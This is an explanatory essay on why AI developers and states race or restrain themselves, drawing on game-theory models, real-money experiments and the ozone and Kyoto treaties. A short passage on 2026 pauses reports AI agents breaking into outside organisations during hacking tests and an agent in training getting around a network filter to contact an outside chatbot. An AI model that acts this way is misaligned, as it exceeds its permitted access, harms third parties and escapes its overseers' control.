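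In both models, teams choose their precautions once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let two firms speed up, slow down or stop at any moment while watching each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both keep to the pace of safety knowledge. Both are better off at the safe pace if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above 5%, because the extra growth no longer makes up for the risk. But they may still race, because at intermediate levels of risk racing and restraint are both stable, and what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other. Racing stops being stable only when the risk is high.

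Transparency helps in this model because a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond at once, which leaves the rival little to gain from speeding up. If firms can hide their latest systems for a while, one of them can build a lead before the other notices, and restraint becomes harder to sustain. So whether transparency is dangerous depends largely on whether developers can still react to what they learn.

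### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the effect of a single company slowing down. Three laboratories race from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When each uses half its computing power for research into more capable systems, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one laboratory cuts that research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A rule that made all three cut the research almost to nothing would lower it to 6%.

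If the rivals had not reacted, the danger would have been about 61%. The careful laboratory's own restraint therefore lowers the danger by about 14 percentage points, and its rivals' reaction lowers it by about 4 more. In the identity for counting an actor's effect, induced change is about 0.3. Gan notes that rivals instead speed up after a small cut by one laboratory if the prize for winning is small compared with what each laboratory would be worth without it.

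Three laboratories that would gladly slow down together can each be unwilling to slow down alone. In Gan's baseline, a racing laboratory accepts a month's delay only if it removes 33 times as much danger as would justify the same delay under a common rule. This is because the laboratory counts only its own third of the danger and fears losing its place in the market, which would not change under a common rule.

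The 75% starting risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is far above the medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. With a starting risk of 25%, the gap between racing and a common rule narrows from 69 points to 21, so the finding that a common rule is safer than racing is more reliable than the estimate of how much safer it is.

Other research suggests that a laggard's reaction depends on how far behind it is and what it stands to lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field. If both consider a loss of control bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest, even if the other races. In other cases, the leader pauses but the laggard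 races, because the laggard sees a small chance of overtaking and fears catastrophe less. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, is more encouraging about weak or only moderately hostile laggards, which do not use a risky technology unless they catch up with the leader.

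Real people seem to take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who lagged behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their choices also depended on their opponent's earlier choices, so careful play could influence a rival. But the players had much less at stake than a company or government does, and nobody's safety depended on what they chose.

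### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, once promised the kind of restraint examined in these models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set levels of capability and the protections each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, explains that the company committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

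On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic instead publishes risk reports, has outsiders review some of them, and recommends safety measures for the whole industry. It would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to the newsletter Transformer.

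Critics called this a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

The race models support part of Anthropic's reasoning. A lone pause achieves much less than a common one, and a developer without a lead may just be replaced by someone less careful. But competitors were already racing in 2023, and a promise to pause is valuable only if the developer keeps it when pausing would set it back. By withdrawing its promise under competitive pressure, Anthropic made it harder for any developer to reassure its rivals with a similar one.

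The company could have replaced its promise with a conditional commitment, which binds only if named others act too. For example, it could have promised to stop at a given level of capability if OpenAI and Google did the same. This would not have put the company at a disadvantage while the others raced, and it would have given them a reason to consider stopping.

### The pauses of 2026

Five months later, parts of the industry did pause after accidents of their own. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had probably broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had suspended for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company held back its largest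 planned training run until 28 August.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that training run and then announced a broader pause for its most capable models, covering other training, testing and any work in which they use software tools. According to Reuters, the company also shelved a model planned for release in October. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident of its additional safeguards,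 and by 7 October there was no public sign that it had resumed.

Rivals did not visibly slow down in response. Elon Musk's xAI released a model on 12 August, Anthropic released models on 1 and 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September. Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Release dates are weak evidence, because companies finish most of the training well before a release and may have slowed research that outsiders cannot see.

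These pauses also differ from the restraint in the models. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work that had already caused trouble for other organisations and could have exposed the two companies to lawsuits and new regulation. A company has good selfish reasons to do that whatever its rivals do, but much weaker ones to hold back a profitable system that has caused no trouble yet.

### Calls to slow down together

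In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Fudenberg and Koh recount that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

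Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and within days its promise led Sam Altman to pledge that OpenAI would do the same. However, outside evaluators slow a company down only a little, and Amodei did not offer to slow down alone. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House later that month doesn't limit speed either.

The evaluators could still make a later slowdown easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is hard to sustain while firms can hide their newest systems. Evaluators could give a company's rivals less reason to fear that it is secretly racing ahead, but only if they are allowed to share their findings outside the company.

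### What a careful leader can still change

A developer with a lead can use it to improve safety, but how much that helps depends on what people do with the extra months. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. If the research taught people nothing, delay would only prolong the time they live with dangerous systems. Slowing down also gains less time than one might expect, because the supply of computing power keeps growing. In Gan's model, a laboratory that halves its research share reaches the same point after 22 months instead of 18.

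Sharing safety methods can achieve more than perfecting one's own systems. In the example of five developers, a method that cuts everyone's risk by a fifth reduces the danger as much as perfect safety at one company. But rivals have to adopt the method, and they may respond to the added safety by going faster. In Gan's model, laboratories speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

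A leader can also offer knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses pacts in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact needs no outside enforcement if both sides gain more from keeping it than from breaking it, but they do not always.

A developer can have its greatest influence by showing governments what is practical. According to GovAI, safety policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. Those laws also apply to competitors that never made a voluntary promise, and they remain in force after a company changes its mind. Anthropic's original policy may therefore have done more for safety by shaping these laws than it would have by making one company pause.

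If a government hosts leading AI developers, how much its caution protects it depends largely on whether another country would take over the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should therefore work on AI safety both alone and with others. If that is right, foreign competition would offset less of the benefit of American restraint than opponents of restraint claim, and American haste could provoke the race it aims to win. But China's intentions could change, and outsiders have limited knowledge of them.

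### When a government gains by paying alone

A large country can have selfish reasons to spend heavily on preventing catastrophes, even if nobody else contributes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider spending less than $400 billion over ten years on measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and assume this would make a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people 0.1 percentage points less likely.

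Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit might come only after ten years, Shulman and Thornley discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. The package passes the test even though this calculation excludes lives abroad and future generations.

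The weakest part of this calculation is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 percentage points more likely. Most of the cost is for measures against pandemics, and at most about $10 billion is for AI. At the same valuation, spending $10 billion on AI safety would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a modest requirement, though it is hard to be sure that spending on research would meet it.

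This resembles the case for large economies to cut emissions alone, and like that case, it is weaker for small ones. A country of 10 million people that valued lives as highly as the United States does would gain about $20 billion from the same reduction in risk, a thirty-third of the US gain. Some measures are too expensive for even the United States to take alone. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that would also lower the risk by 0.1 points, which would be worthwhile only if several countries shared the cost.

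If Shulman and Thornley are right, free riding explains only part of the inaction on AI risk too, because governments could spend more for their own citizens' sake before there is a treaty.

### Protection at home

A country with no AI developer of its own can still reduce the harm a catastrophe would do to it. In the example of five developers, making one of them perfectly safe lowers the chance of catastrophe by about a sixth. A country that cut its own losses from a catastrophe by a sixth would lower its expected losses by the same amount, without having to influence anyone abroad.

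Cyber defence offers some of the clearest opportunities for self-protection. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm, a program that spread itself between computers, disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it exploited two months earlier, and installing it would have protected the hospitals' machines. The following month, the shipping company Maersk lost most of its network to another attack, and rebuilt it with the help of a copy in Ghana that a power cut had happened to disconnect. Prompt updates, offline backups and staff who can work on paper for a few days help against attacks by criminals, foreign governments and runaway AI agents.

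Defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, but Rendall and colleagues warn that AI is also a powerful tool for breaking through cyber defences. If attackers need only hours to exploit a newly published flaw, a hospital that installs updates once a month will install the fix too late.

Better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and wastewater monitoring would also help in a pandemic, whether the disease came from an animal, a laboratory accident or someone who had used AI to design it. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. On that estimate, it would be worth spending up to $32 billion a year to lower the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points, even if AI posed no danger.

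These defences work best against damage that people can contain and repair. But if a developer permanently lost control of a system far more capable than the people trying to stop it, a well-prepared country would be almost as exposed as its neighbours.

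## Why voluntary coalitions stay small, and what has enlarged them

A country that cannot protect itself alone has to change what others do, most directly through an agreement in which several countries limit themselves together. Nobody can force a sovereign country to join or stay in such an agreement, so economists ask which agreements would survive on self-interest alone. They call a coalition stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

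Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, trace this test to a 1983 study by d'Aspremont and others of price-fixing cartels. A company outside a cartel can sell at the cartel's high price without limiting its own output, much as a country outside a climate treaty benefits from the milder climate without cutting its own emissions. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), applied the test to environmental treaties and found that only two or three countries would typically join without further incentives.

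### Where the number three comes from

Suppose there are N identical countries. Each gains b from every unit of emissions that anyone cuts, and cutting q units costs it cq²/2, so each further unit is more expensive than the last. If all countries together cut Q units, then for each of them

**payoff = bQ − cq²/2**

A country outside the coalition cuts emissions until the next unit of cuts costs it as much as it gains. After q units, the next one costs cq and brings the country a benefit of b, so it stops at q = b/c. In a coalition of k countries, each member also counts the benefit to the other members, so a unit is worth kb and each member cuts kb/c.

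Now let one of the k members leave. Its own cut falls from kb/c to b/c, which saves it (k² − 1)/2, measured in units of b²/c. The other k − 1 members have one country fewer to care about, so each of them cuts b/c less. The total therefore falls by (k − 1)b/c because of the leaver and by the same amount because of the others, and the leaver loses 2(k − 1) in benefits. It gains by leaving if

**(k² − 1)/2 > 2(k − 1)**

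Dividing both sides by (k − 1)/2 gives k + 1 > 4, so a member gains by leaving when the coalition has more than three members. With exactly three, a member does equally well by staying or leaving, and economists usually assume it stays.

The table works this out for ten countries with b = c = 1.

| Members | Total cut | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider | Payoff of a member that leaves |
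|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 8 | 66 | 34 | 65.5 | 51.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

With ten countries, full cooperation would give each one more than five times what it gets without a coalition, but the stable coalition of three raises the total cut only from 10 to 16. The limit stays at three however many countries there are. With 200 countries, the coalition would raise the total cut from 200 to 206, while full cooperation would raise it to 40,000.

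### What the result depends on

The exact number depends on the payoff used here. Grabisch and colleagues cite a proof that at most four countries join if benefits and costs are both quadratic. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, used a simpler game and found that full cooperation can fail with only three countries in some problems and hold with 200 in others. However, all 200 cooperate only when they have little to gain from it.

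Real countries also differ in size. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, gave the countries in the model different populations and kept everything else equal. At most two countries join the coalition, usually the two largest. If the largest has more than twice as many people as the second largest, it acts alone. With today's populations, the pair would be India and China.

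The most important assumption is what the other countries do after one leaves. In the table, they carry on with a slightly smaller effort, so a country that leaves the group of ten gets 81.5 instead of 50. If the whole agreement collapsed, the leaver would get only 9.5, and nobody would leave. Some economists assume such a collapse and conclude that a treaty of all countries can last. But the nine remaining countries get 41.5 each if they carry on and 9.5 if they give up, so a country thinking of leaving has little reason to believe they would give up.

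Countries that deal with each other year after year could punish a defector for a while and then resume cooperation. Treaties still achieve little in the repeated game of this kind in Barrett's 1994 paper. The game allows only punishments that the remaining countries would still choose to carry out, rather than renegotiate, when the time came.

Foresight helps more. In the models Grabisch and colleagues call farsighted, a country deciding whether to leave considers who would leave after it. Suppose eight of the ten countries cooperate. If one left, two others would gain by following, leaving five. The first to leave would then get 29.5 instead of 34, so it stays. With eight members, the ten countries together cut 66 units, about four times as much as with three. The coalition of eight holds only if every government works out the same chain of departures and trusts that the others have too.

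Schmidt and colleagues also tested the theory's prediction that a government that cares only about damage to its own people will set a carbon price in proportion to its population. By that logic, the American price should be about 33 times the Swedish one, but in 2020 the average price was about $0.73 a tonne in the United States and $67 in Sweden. Across 195 countries, those with larger populations did not tend to have higher prices, and the result held after the researchers controlled for income, governance, fossil-fuel use and other differences.

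Carbon prices are an incomplete measure of climate policy, since some governments rely on subsidies and regulations instead. Still, the absence of a size effect counts against the view that free riding explains most weak climate policy. It is consistent with fossil-fuel producers influencing policy, and with a survey cited by Schmidt and colleagues, in which climate experts named special interests as a serious obstacle more often than free riding. It also means that some small countries do more than the model predicts, so a coalition may have more willing founders.

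A limit of two or three members is less discouraging for AI than for climate, because so few countries build frontier systems. If the danger depends only on what the United States and China do, a coalition of two includes every country it needs. But in the model, a country that restrains itself only gives others a free benefit. In a race, it may also give its rival the lead, which can make an agreement hard to sustain even between two countries.

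### Fear of a common threshold

In the model above, damage grows smoothly, so one country's departure never causes a catastrophe. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) uses the same payoff but adds a known threshold for catastrophe, which can make a treaty among all countries stable. Researchers have tested how well people cope with such thresholds in games played for real money.

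*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes the best-known experiment. Students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept whatever they had left. If not, they lost it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group. Ten groups played at each level of risk. Five reached €120 when the risk was 90%, one when it was 50% and none when it was 10%.

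The failures at 10% are unsurprising. A player who gave nothing could expect to keep €36 if the group missed the target, whereas reaching it cost €20 a head. At 90%, such a player could expect to keep only €4, so five failures out of ten are harder to justify. Barrett blames the rules, which did not let the players talk to each other. In a similar game by Tavoni and others, the computer first made half the players contribute while the rest paid nothing, which left the contributors poorer. The richer players went on giving much less than the poorer ones. When players could announce what they intended to give, the richer ones offered to make up the difference and groups avoided catastrophe far more often.

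Talking is not enough to avert a catastrophe if nobody knows how much action is needed. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg had groups of ten players buy chips to avert a catastrophe. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each, and every chip bought earned each player 5 cents. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. Before choosing, the players exchanged nonbinding proposals and pledges.

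When the group knew it needed 150 chips to avoid catastrophe, it had to contribute all the cheap chips and half of the expensive ones. A player who held back the last chip needed saved €1 and lost €15.05. When the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That was worth 15 cents to the player who bought it, plus the 5 cents the chip earned anyway. An expensive chip cost €1, so a selfish player kept the money, although the chip would have been worth €2 to the ten players together.

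The table compares the same calculation for each range with the success rates in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports these rates.

| Where the threshold could lie | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | 80% |
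| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Cooperation broke down at almost the exact point where a chip was no longer worth its price to the person buying it. In Barrett's theory, uncertainty about the size of the loss harms cooperation much less, because a country unsure how bad a catastrophe would be can still base its decision on the average loss it expects.

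Scientists might narrow the range as a threshold gets closer, for instance by noticing that an ice sheet recovers more slowly from each warm year. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether such a warning would help, using a game in which groups of six had to collect enough money to reach a threshold somewhere between $0 and $240. Halfway through, ten groups learned that the threshold lay between $108 and $132, and their contributions then rose sharply. Seven of them collected at least $120, the average threshold, compared with three of the ten groups that got no warning, but with so few groups the difference could be due to chance. Only two of the seven collected the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although it would have cost each member just $22. A vaguer warning, that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, made little difference.

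Estimates of climate thresholds are far less precise. Barrett cites a study that put the threshold for losing the large polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, a range of about 22% either side of the midpoint. Groups in the chip game failed even when the range was 7% either side. The threat of tipping may even do harm. In the model in *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025), it strengthens free riding, so emissions rise and the stable coalition shrinks.

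The uncertainty about AI is of a worse kind, because nobody knows at what level of capability developers would lose control of a system, whether there is one such level or many, or how likely each possibility is. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, groups did especially badly when they knew neither the threshold nor how likely each possible value was. Fear of catastrophe alone is therefore unlikely to keep AI developers cooperating. Tests that detect dangerous abilities early could help, but the experiments suggest that rivals would need to agree quite closely on what the results mean.

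### Changing what it costs to stay out

If staying out of a treaty carries no natural penalty, countries can write the treaty so that a country that stays out is worse off. One way is a minimum-participation clause, under which the treaty binds nobody until enough countries have joined. Suppose the ten countries in the example agree that their treaty takes effect only if all ten sign. A country that refuses can no longer count on the effort of the other nine. It would get 9.5 by refusing and 50 by signing, so it signs.

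If nine countries have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine would do better to drop the clause requiring all ten and go ahead anyway, and the tenth may count on that. The clause also gives each country a veto, which it can use to demand favours. Lowering the minimum to eight avoids the veto but lets two countries free-ride, each with a payoff of 65.5 against a member's 34, so every country has a reason to wait and see whether eight others join.

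Members can also pay outsiders to join. In the example, moving from three members to four raises each original member's payoff by 2.5 and lowers the newcomer's by 1.5, so the three could easily compensate the newcomer. But each of the three would then get 13.5 after paying its share, compared with 15.5 if it left. Payments between identical countries therefore enlarge a coalition only if the original members have bound themselves to stay. Payments achieve more when countries differ, for instance when those that would suffer most from the damage pay others that care less about it.

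Penalties can also keep countries in a coalition, by making it worse to be outside. A member of a coalition of k countries gains (k − 1)(k − 3)/2 by leaving, so the penalty must be larger than that. For four countries it must exceed 1.5, but for ten it must exceed 31.5, which is more than three times what a country gets without any cooperation. A trade ban has the advantage of hurting outsiders more as the coalition grows, because they lose more of their customers. A ban by only two countries has little effect on outsiders, but once most of the market is inside the coalition, the remaining countries do better by joining. Nordhaus's proposed climate club would use tariffs in the same way.

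### "I will if you will"

Countries can also change what they negotiate about. Shortly before the Paris conference, MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015) argued in *How to design climate negotiations* that individual pledges and reviews would not solve the free-rider problem. They wanted countries to negotiate a common commitment that each would accept only if the others did too.

The ten-country example shows why this could make such a difference. A country that chooses only its own cut picks 1 unit, because it pays the whole cost of any further unit and gets a tenth of the benefit. If the same country could choose one cut for all ten to make, it would pick 10 units each, because its payoff when each cuts q is 10q − q²/2, which is highest at q = 10. It is still selfish, but each unit it adds to the common commitment brings nine more from the others.

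A common commitment is easiest to negotiate if it is a single number. *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation* (Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, 2015) proposes a carbon price, which each government could implement through a tax, tradable permits or both. Negotiating a separate limit for every country would reopen the argument about who should do more.

In practice, countries would propose different prices. A poor country that depends on coal would want a lower price than a rich country that imports its fuel, and if everyone must agree, the lowest proposal becomes the common price. Payments to poorer countries could raise it. A common commitment also does not stop a country from refusing to take part, so it still needs a minimum-participation clause or a penalty for refusing.

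One actor can apply the same principle without a conference if it states its condition precisely. The EU's offer to raise its 2020 target if other developed countries made "comparable" efforts left room for argument over which efforts qualified. An AI company that offered to stop if its rivals did would likewise have to specify what evidence it would accept that they had stopped. The three laboratories in Gan's model would slow down together but not alone, and an actor gives up least by making a conditional offer in that situation.

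### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty that protects the ozone layer combined most of these devices. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, drift up to the ozone layer and destroy it, letting through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chemists described the danger in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. In September 1987 two dozen countries agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

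The United States had strong reasons of its own to act. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained an estimated $1,363 billion, about 65 times the cost. Estimates that reach so far ahead are rough, but even a tenth of these benefits would have far exceeded the cost. The Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to none.

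Self-interest on that scale explains why the United States took part, but not why almost every other country did. The protocol could take effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so countries that ratified early knew they would not be bound while most of the large consumers stayed out. It came into force on schedule in January 1989.

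Its members then restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. From 1990 they stopped importing CFCs from them, and from 1993 they also stopped exporting CFCs to them. They later extended the import ban to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that stayed out would thus lose both suppliers and customers. South Korea, a growing exporter of such products, joined in 1992, by most accounts partly for this reason. According to Barrett, the trade restrictions helped turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which each country wants to join if the others do, though he gives them only part of the credit for the treaty's success.

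A ban on trade was less likely to sway China and India, which had huge home markets and could make CFCs themselves. Both had refused to sign in 1987 because rich countries had caused the problem and the substitutes cost more. The treaty already gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 its members added a fund that pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes, and they accepted that poorer countries' ability to comply would depend on this money. They set the budget for the first three years at $160 million, to rise by $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion for projects in poorer countries, which is far less than the benefits to the United States alone.

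The members also tightened the limits as substitutes became cheaper, and brought the end of CFC production in rich countries forward to 1996. Every country has since ratified the protocol, and they have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it covers. A 2022 United Nations scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, did rise after 2012, and scientists used data from monitoring stations to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the findings were published.

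The measures were introduced within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The problem was also an easy one, because a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to profit from selling the substitutes.

### Why Kyoto could not copy it

Ten years later, negotiators in Kyoto agreed that industrial countries would cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. Barrett attributes the protocol's failure mainly to its lack of enforcement. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30% of it. But this penalty depended on the country agreeing to a target for that period, and it could leave the protocol before then. Canada, which was far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011 and faced no penalty.

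The Kyoto Protocol had a weak minimum-participation clause. The treaty would take effect once 55 countries had ratified it, including industrial countries that accounted for at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. The United States accounted for 36%, so the others could go ahead without it, and they did after President Bush rejected the treaty in 2001. To reach 55%, they then needed Russia, which accounted for 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. Russian industry had collapsed in the 1990s, so Russia could meet its target without doing anything and had permits left over to sell.

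Kyoto also let companies and governments in rich countries pay for emissions cuts in poorer ones and count those cuts towards their own targets, but the poorer countries accepted no limits in return. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, only countries that had joined and accepted limits could draw on the fund.

A trade ban would have been much harder to design for fossil fuels than for CFCs. CFCs were in a short list of products, whereas people burn fossil fuels to make and transport almost everything they trade. Banning all such goods from countries outside the treaty would have hurt the members badly, so outsiders would have had little reason to believe the members would impose a ban. The members would also have had to impose it on the world's largest economy.

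The underlying incentives were also worse. In 2000 Nordhaus and his colleague Joseph Boyer estimated that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Later research suggests that the damage from warming is considerably greater, but American politicians were working with figures like these. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or exempt developing countries.

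Most countries that retained their Kyoto targets met them, yet world carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. The Paris Agreement later attracted nearly every country by letting each choose its own target, with no penalty for missing it. The number of members is therefore a poor measure of a coalition's effect, unless those members have promised more than they would have done anyway.

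A treaty on frontier AI would share some of Montreal's advantages. A few companies build the most capable systems, and they depend on chips that only a few suppliers can make, so a coalition that included the right countries could threaten outsiders with a serious loss. Several proposals for coalitions of middle powers rely on this. But CFC makers could keep their customers by switching to a substitute, whereas nobody has yet found a safe substitute for frontier AI that earns its developers as much. Also, no estimate of AI's danger is as widely accepted among governments as the ozone estimate was among the Americans.

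## Leading by example and the spread of norms between states

A country that cannot assemble a coalition can still limit its own conduct and hope that others copy it. Other states may reciprocate by doing more themselves, or learn from the example that a policy is practical or a danger is real. The example can also help establish a norm, a shared expectation about how respectable states behave, so that a government that ignores it loses standing. An example that works in one of these ways may fail in the others.

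### Returning the favour

*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) measured reciprocity among 44 students in Zurich. In groups of four, each student had 20 tokens to keep or give to a common project. Every token given paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the group received 1.6 tokens while the giver lost 0.6. Each student stated how much they would give for every possible average gift by the other three, and also chose one gift without knowing what the others would do. They played only once, so nobody could profit from a reputation for generosity.

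| How students responded as others gave more | Students | Average gift without knowing what others gave |
|---|---|---|
| Gave more (conditional cooperators) | 22 | 8.4 tokens |
| Gave nothing whatever others did (free riders) | 13 | 2.0 tokens |
| Gave more up to about half the tokens, then less | 6 | 9.0 tokens |
| Other patterns | 3 | 12.7 tokens |

Half the students were therefore willing to follow an example, but only four matched the others' giving exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less. If such people play repeatedly, each responds to the average by giving a little less, so giving declines. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) confirmed that this wish to give less than others drives the decline.

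Suppose half of all countries match 80% of any rise in the average restraint of the others, and the other half do not respond, so the average response is 40%. If one country gives up 100 units of a harmful activity, the others together give up about 40 in response, then 16 more in response to that, then about 6, and so on. These responses add up to about 67 units, so induced change is 0.67 regardless of the number of countries. With 15% leakage, a country that causes 2% of the harm and stops entirely would lower the total by 3%, compared with 1.7% if no other country responded.

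That nearly doubles the effect, but it is far below the induced change of 24 that such a country would need to halve the total. If 30% of countries never responded and all the others matched perfectly, induced change would be only about 2.3.

Experiments with a visible leader are somewhat more encouraging. In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Güth, Levati and colleagues, 2007), one member of each group gave before the rest. Groups with a leader gave more than groups without one, and they gave most when the leader could also exclude people from the group. It made no significant difference whether one person always led or the members took turns. But when groups had to appoint their own leader, only a minority managed to, although having one would have made them much better off. Several other experiments found that leaders had little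 or no effect.

### Learning from a costly example

An example can also reveal what the leader knows. In *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (1998), the economist Benjamin Hermalin asked why anyone would follow a leader who has a reason to mislead them. In his model, only the leader of a team knows how much the team's work is worth. She gains from the others' effort whatever the work is worth, so she would always tell them it is worth a lot. The others have no reason to believe her unless she first works harder than she would if the work were worth little.

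The ten-country model of treaties shows how this could work between states. With costs as before, a country acting alone cuts b units, where b is its gain from each unit that anyone cuts. Suppose b is either 1 or 2, and only country A knows which. If A could persuade the other nine that b is 2, they would each cut 2 units instead of 1, and A would gain even if it was lying.

Suppose A acts first instead. If b is 1 and A shows this by cutting 1 unit, its payoff is 9.5. If A bluffs by cutting s units, and the others believe b is 2 and cut 18 units in total, its payoff is s + 18 − s²/2. This is less than 9.5 once s is above about 5.2, so A would gain nothing by bluffing with a larger cut. If b is 2, A gets about 33 by cutting about 5.2 units, compared with 20 if it cuts 2 units and the others assume the danger is small. A therefore makes the larger cut, and the others respond by cutting 9 extra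 units in total, an induced change of about 1.7 units for each unit A cuts.

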